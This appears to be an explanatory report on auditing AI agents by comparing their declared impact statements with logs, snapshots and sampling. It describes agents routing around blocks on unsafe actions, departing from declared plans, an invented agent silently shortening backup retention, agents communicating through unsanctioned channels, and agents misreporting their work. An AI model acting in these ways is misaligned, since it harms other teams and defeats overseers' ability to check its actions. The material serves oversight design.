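An operator can use software for most of its checking. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on controlling agents and sorted the checks they found by when they take place. A check before execution can reject a plan before it does any harm, but it needs the complete plan. A check during execution examines each action just before it runs, so it works even if the agent plans as it goes, but it cannot examine actions the agent has not yet proposed. A check after execution can examine the whole record, but it is too late to prevent any of the actions.

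Of the 38 studies, 15 involved checks before execution, eight during it and six after it, while the other nine were not tied to a particular time. These counts are rough, because a repeated search found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. They suggest that researchers have paid the least attention to checks after execution, which is when environmental follow-up takes place.

An operator has reason to examine an agent's finished job as well as each step, even when software blocks unsafe actions along the way. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that handled transactions for customers. Software blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and nobody has repeated it.

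Software can make these comparisons only if it can interpret the statement. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models preserved the meaning of ordinary prose only 25% to 34% of the time when translating it into a formal planning language. An agent that fills in typed fields, such as a list of volume identifiers, avoids most of that translation.

### Whether the agent did what it declared

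The simplest comparison is between the actions in the statement and those in the log. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents keep to their own plans. The study used three openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model wrote a plan for a task and then received that plan as part of its instructions. It chose its actions one at a time, and nothing forced it to follow the plan.

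Software checked whether each run had followed its plan. It first removed any text from the plan that did not call for an action, then tried to match each remaining step to something the agent had done, using rules about the type of action and its target. A run passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

The table shows the share of runs that passed, with the range across the three models.

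| Type of task | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as 22% to 45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on software repair. Agents generally did worst on long plans, though some of the figures for 8–10 steps come from very few runs. Part of the decline occurs because longer plans have more steps that can go wrong. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step in its place would complete a four-step plan 41% of the time and an eight-step plan 17% of the time.

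The matching itself is uncertain. Two people who judged 100 of the housework runs agreed on 71. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the software's agreement with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34). Much of the difficulty comes from loosely worded plans, such as "identify the location of a pillow", which leaves more room for argument than "delete volume 17".

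This rule would also be too lenient for an impact statement, because it ignores extra actions. An agent that carried out every declared step and also emptied a colleague's folder would pass. An operator also needs to check that the statement covers every logged action that changed something. An undeclared deletion matters far more for safety than a declared step the agent skipped, unless that step was a safeguard.

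Some departures from a declaration are sensible. In one of the housework runs, an agent opened the fridge to look for a tomato and then found it on the countertop. It had declared both possibilities, but an agent that had listed only the fridge would still have been right to look elsewhere. Builders change their plans too. Noble and Storey cite a study of 30 British projects, 15 of which changed design after the developer submitted the impact statement. When the Hibernia work moved to a new site, the authorities asked for updated protection plans but not a new assessment.

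A workable rule is to let an agent do less than it declared, as long as it keeps every safeguard, and to require an amended statement before it does anything more or different. Agents will need fewer amendments if they declare likely alternatives at the start, as the agent with the tomato did.

Oota and colleagues also closed the gap by building executors, programs that control the order of the work so that the order does not depend on the model's memory. One type, for example, works through a fixed list, while another divides the task into smaller goals and hands them out in turn. These executors keep to the planned order by design, so the researchers did not score them with the matching rule.

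The executors also made agents more successful. With DeepSeek, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on housework and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The 92% came from an executor that tries several plans, each from a fresh start, and keeps the best result, which a company cannot do with a permanent deletion. The executor that divides up the task reached 84% without this advantage. When DeepSeek had to choose the type of executor itself, it succeeded 72% of the time.

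An executor that does the steps in the right order may still run out of time. In the housework tasks, the agents that divided up their tasks finished every step of the plan in only 30% to 41% of cases. An operator should therefore arrange a job so that it is safe to stop at any point. If the agent makes and tests all its copies before it deletes the first volume, an interruption may add some storage fees but loses no data.

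### Whether the action had the declared effect

An agent can run exactly the command it declared and get a different result. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls this a silent failure when the action takes effect in the wrong place and nothing reports an error. A clean failure, in which the system refuses the action, is much less dangerous because the agent knows to try again.

Althoubi tested checks that run before an action and use fixed rules rather than another model. For typed commands, the software checks that the syntax is valid, the program exists and the program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option cut the false alarm rate to 7% without missing any more errors. A check typically took less than 3 milliseconds.

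Four-fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, far more than an operator would see in practice. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 commands were invalid, the improved version would flag about 96 of them, along with about 690 valid ones. To deal with this, Althoubi lets the syntax and program checks block a command, because they caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms. A suspicious option produces only a warning, which the agent can look into.

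The experiment with changes to code has a clearer lesson for impact statements. Althoubi tested different ways of identifying the text to replace, using 640 edits to 224 files. When a file had shifted by a single line, 99.1% of the edits that relied on line numbers silently corrupted it. Edits that quoted the old text exactly never went to the wrong place, because they failed cleanly if the text was not there. An agent that declares it will delete "the first 40 volumes on the list" runs the same risk as an edit that relies on line numbers, since a colleague may add a volume before the deletion runs. Permanent identifiers avoid this. A fingerprint of each volume's contents, a short code computed from the data, would also show whether anyone had changed the volume since filing.

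A stricter program, which refused any edit it could not confidently place, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of the edits to single passages in files that had changed, compared with 98% for a looser method. That strictness is worthwhile for permanent deletions, but not for drafts that someone will read anyway.

These checks do not test intent, so a correctly written command to delete the finance archive would pass all of them. Althoubi also assumes an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to evade the check, and most of the errors were artificial. Only 51 commands and edits came from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the share of real mistakes the checks would catch is unknown.

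A dry run goes further by working out the result of an action without carrying it out. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) presents one built for a simulated voice assistant in a car. For example, the car's policy might require closing any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning comes on. If the agent proposes to turn on the air conditioning while the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the software calculates the car's resulting state and sends the agent an instruction to add two commands to close them. If the software cannot predict what an action will do, it marks the result as unknown. A dry run for an impact statement should do the same, because a reader could take a blank to mean "no effect".

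Bouchekir and colleagues tested the whole system, which includes many other checks, on 30 tasks with three attempts at each. Average success rose from 60% to 67%. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts rose from 50% to 53%, a gain of one task. The system did best when code could look up the answer and worst when the agent had to decide whether a request was ambiguous. It processed more than four times as much text as the organisers' basic agent and took 19 seconds a turn instead of three.

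The operator can compare snapshots of the same objects taken before and after the agent acts. Rabbit Lake shows why software should take both in the same way. The first snapshot is a baseline that requires almost no effort, but only if the operator takes it before the agent starts.

Noble and Storey argue that Canadian follow-up put too much weight on whether forecasts were accurate, and they would instead ask whether the project had met its environmental objectives. An agent that forecast the loss of two live volumes and then lost two would be accurate, but it would have missed the company's objective of losing none. Where logs make it easy to check both accuracy and objectives, an operator can do so. The operator can use forecast errors to improve later estimates, and may need to change the job itself if it missed an objective.

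### Looking for effects that nobody declared

Effects missing from the statement are the hardest to find, because nothing in it indicates where to look. A snapshot of the 40 volumes will not show that the agent changed a setting elsewhere, so the operator has to check everything the agent had permission to alter. Narrow permissions reduce this search as well as limiting the damage. If an agent can write to only one storage account, the operator does not have to search the payroll system for direct changes.

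An agent's indirect effects can still appear as errors in other systems. For example, a payroll report may fail because it used a file the agent deleted. The operator can watch for unusual numbers of these errors after each large job. Suppose that four reports fail on an average day and 11 fail on the day after a deletion. If failures are independent, chance alone would produce 11 or more on about one day in 350. But an operator who watches 500 such measures should expect one or two false alarms of this size every day, so one such jump would be weak evidence that the deletion caused the failures.

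A map of which systems use which data can narrow the search, though agents trained to predict such links still missed half of the affected components in real software. People can find some of what is missed. After a large deletion, the operator could ask neighbouring teams whether anything had stopped working, and give everyone a simple way to report problems later. The operator should record any harm they find as an omission from the statement.

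### The storage job from statement to log

The example of the 40 storage volumes shows how the comparisons fit together. Suppose the reviewer has approved a safer version of the job, in which the agent will copy all 40 volumes to a backup store for $200, test each copy, delete the originals and keep the copies for 30 days. The statement declares a saving of $600 a month and no other changes. The rest of this example is invented.

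Before the agent starts, the operator's software takes a snapshot of the volumes and of the backup store's settings. It detects that a machine has begun to use volume 23 since the agent filed its impact statement, and drops that volume from the job. The agent will now do less than it declared, so it does not need a new approval, but the software records why the volume was dropped.

The backup store is full after 35 copies. If the agent started the deletions now, it would destroy four volumes that have no copy. The agent proposes to put the last four copies in a second store for an extra $8. The statement does not mention that store, so the agent files an amendment with the new location, the cost and the reason, and waits for the reviewer to approve it. The original statement stays in the record unchanged, because an agent that could overwrite it would be able to make any departure look planned.

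The agent then tests the copies and deletes the originals. Afterwards, the software compares the amended statement with the log and a second snapshot:

| Declared | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy volumes 1–36 to the main store | 35 copies; volume 23 left out | Less than declared, with a recorded reason |
| Copy volumes 37–40 to the second store | Four copies, all made after approval | Match |
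| Test each copy before deleting its original | 39 tests passed, each before the deletion | Match |
| Delete 40 volumes | 39 deleted | Less than declared, with a recorded reason |
| Save $600 a month | $585 a month | $15 less, because volume 23 remains |
| Make no other changes | Main store now keeps backups for 7 days instead of 30 | Undeclared change |

The serious problem is in the last row. Before filing the amendment, the agent had tried to make room by shortening how long the main store keeps its backups. Unless somebody reverses this, the store will delete the agent's own copies after a week instead of the promised 30 days. It will also delete every other team's backups older than a week, starting with that night's clean-up. An operator that checked only the 39 deletions would have found nothing wrong.

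If the software makes the comparison within minutes, the operator can restore the setting before the clean-up runs. A week later, the backups would be gone, and the log would list their deletion under the automatic clean-up instead of the agent.

No one can yet tell from the comparison whether the agent's 2% forecast was right, because that depends on whether anyone needs the data over the following year.

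### How many statements to audit

Software can compare every log with its impact statement. People are still useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether the statement named everyone the action affected, but they can answer them for only a sample.

If 1% of statements are false, an auditor needs to check 299 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one false statement, because the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. At 15 minutes a check, that takes about 75 hours. If 5% are false, she needs only 59 checks, or about 15 hours. If only one statement in 1,000 is false, she needs 2,995 checks, which is more than most companies can manage.

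These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false statement she examines. If she misses four in ten, the 299 checks become 498.

A simple random sample includes too few of the most dangerous actions. Suppose a company's agents file 3,000 statements in a month, 100 of them concern permanent deletions, and five of those 100 are false. A random sample of 299 statements would include about ten of the 100 and have only a 41% chance of containing at least one of the five. The auditor would do better to check 59 of the permanent deletions and spend the rest of her time on the other 2,900 statements.

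She should draw the sample from the actions in the log, not from the filed statements, because a sample of statements cannot include an action for which no statement was filed. The software should also choose the sample after the work is done, so that an agent cannot take extra care over the actions it knows somebody will check.

### What the log leaves out

All these checks depend on the log, so the agent must have no part in writing it. An agent's own report can be wrong even about simple facts. The car assistant's system checks for this and rejects a reply such as "I have closed all windows" if the agent never sent the command. The storage service should therefore log each deletion itself, where the agent can't edit or erase the entry.

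Operators can make later tampering with the log easy to detect. The software adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the codes that follow. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to a separate system.

This protects existing log entries but cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. An independent count can help. If the company had 500 volumes before the job and 461 after it, and nobody created any in the meantime, the log should contain 39 deletions. The cloud provider's bill is another check, because the provider charges for what exists, regardless of what the agent reported.

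Some effects occur outside any system the operator records. An agent may email a supplier, who then cancels an order by telephone. Agents may also use channels the operator does not know about, as METR found in August 2026 when it investigated unsanctioned communication among OpenAI's agents. A clean log is therefore evidence only that the agent did nothing undeclared in the systems the log covers.

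Harm can also appear after the check. Chapman and colleagues visited one estate in April, when its young trees appeared to be thriving, and returned in August to find many of them dead. Similarly, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have no record of a deletion that the finance team discovered only when it opened its yearly archive. The operator should keep each statement and its log for as long as the harm could take to appear.

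Even a complete record may leave the cause in doubt. Suppose a sales report fails the morning after the agent's deletions, and a colleague updated the reporting software the same night. The snapshots show both changes but not which one broke the report. While the copies still exist, the operator can restore the volumes in a test system and rerun the report with the new software. If it works, the missing data caused the failure. If it still fails, the operator can repeat the test with the old software.
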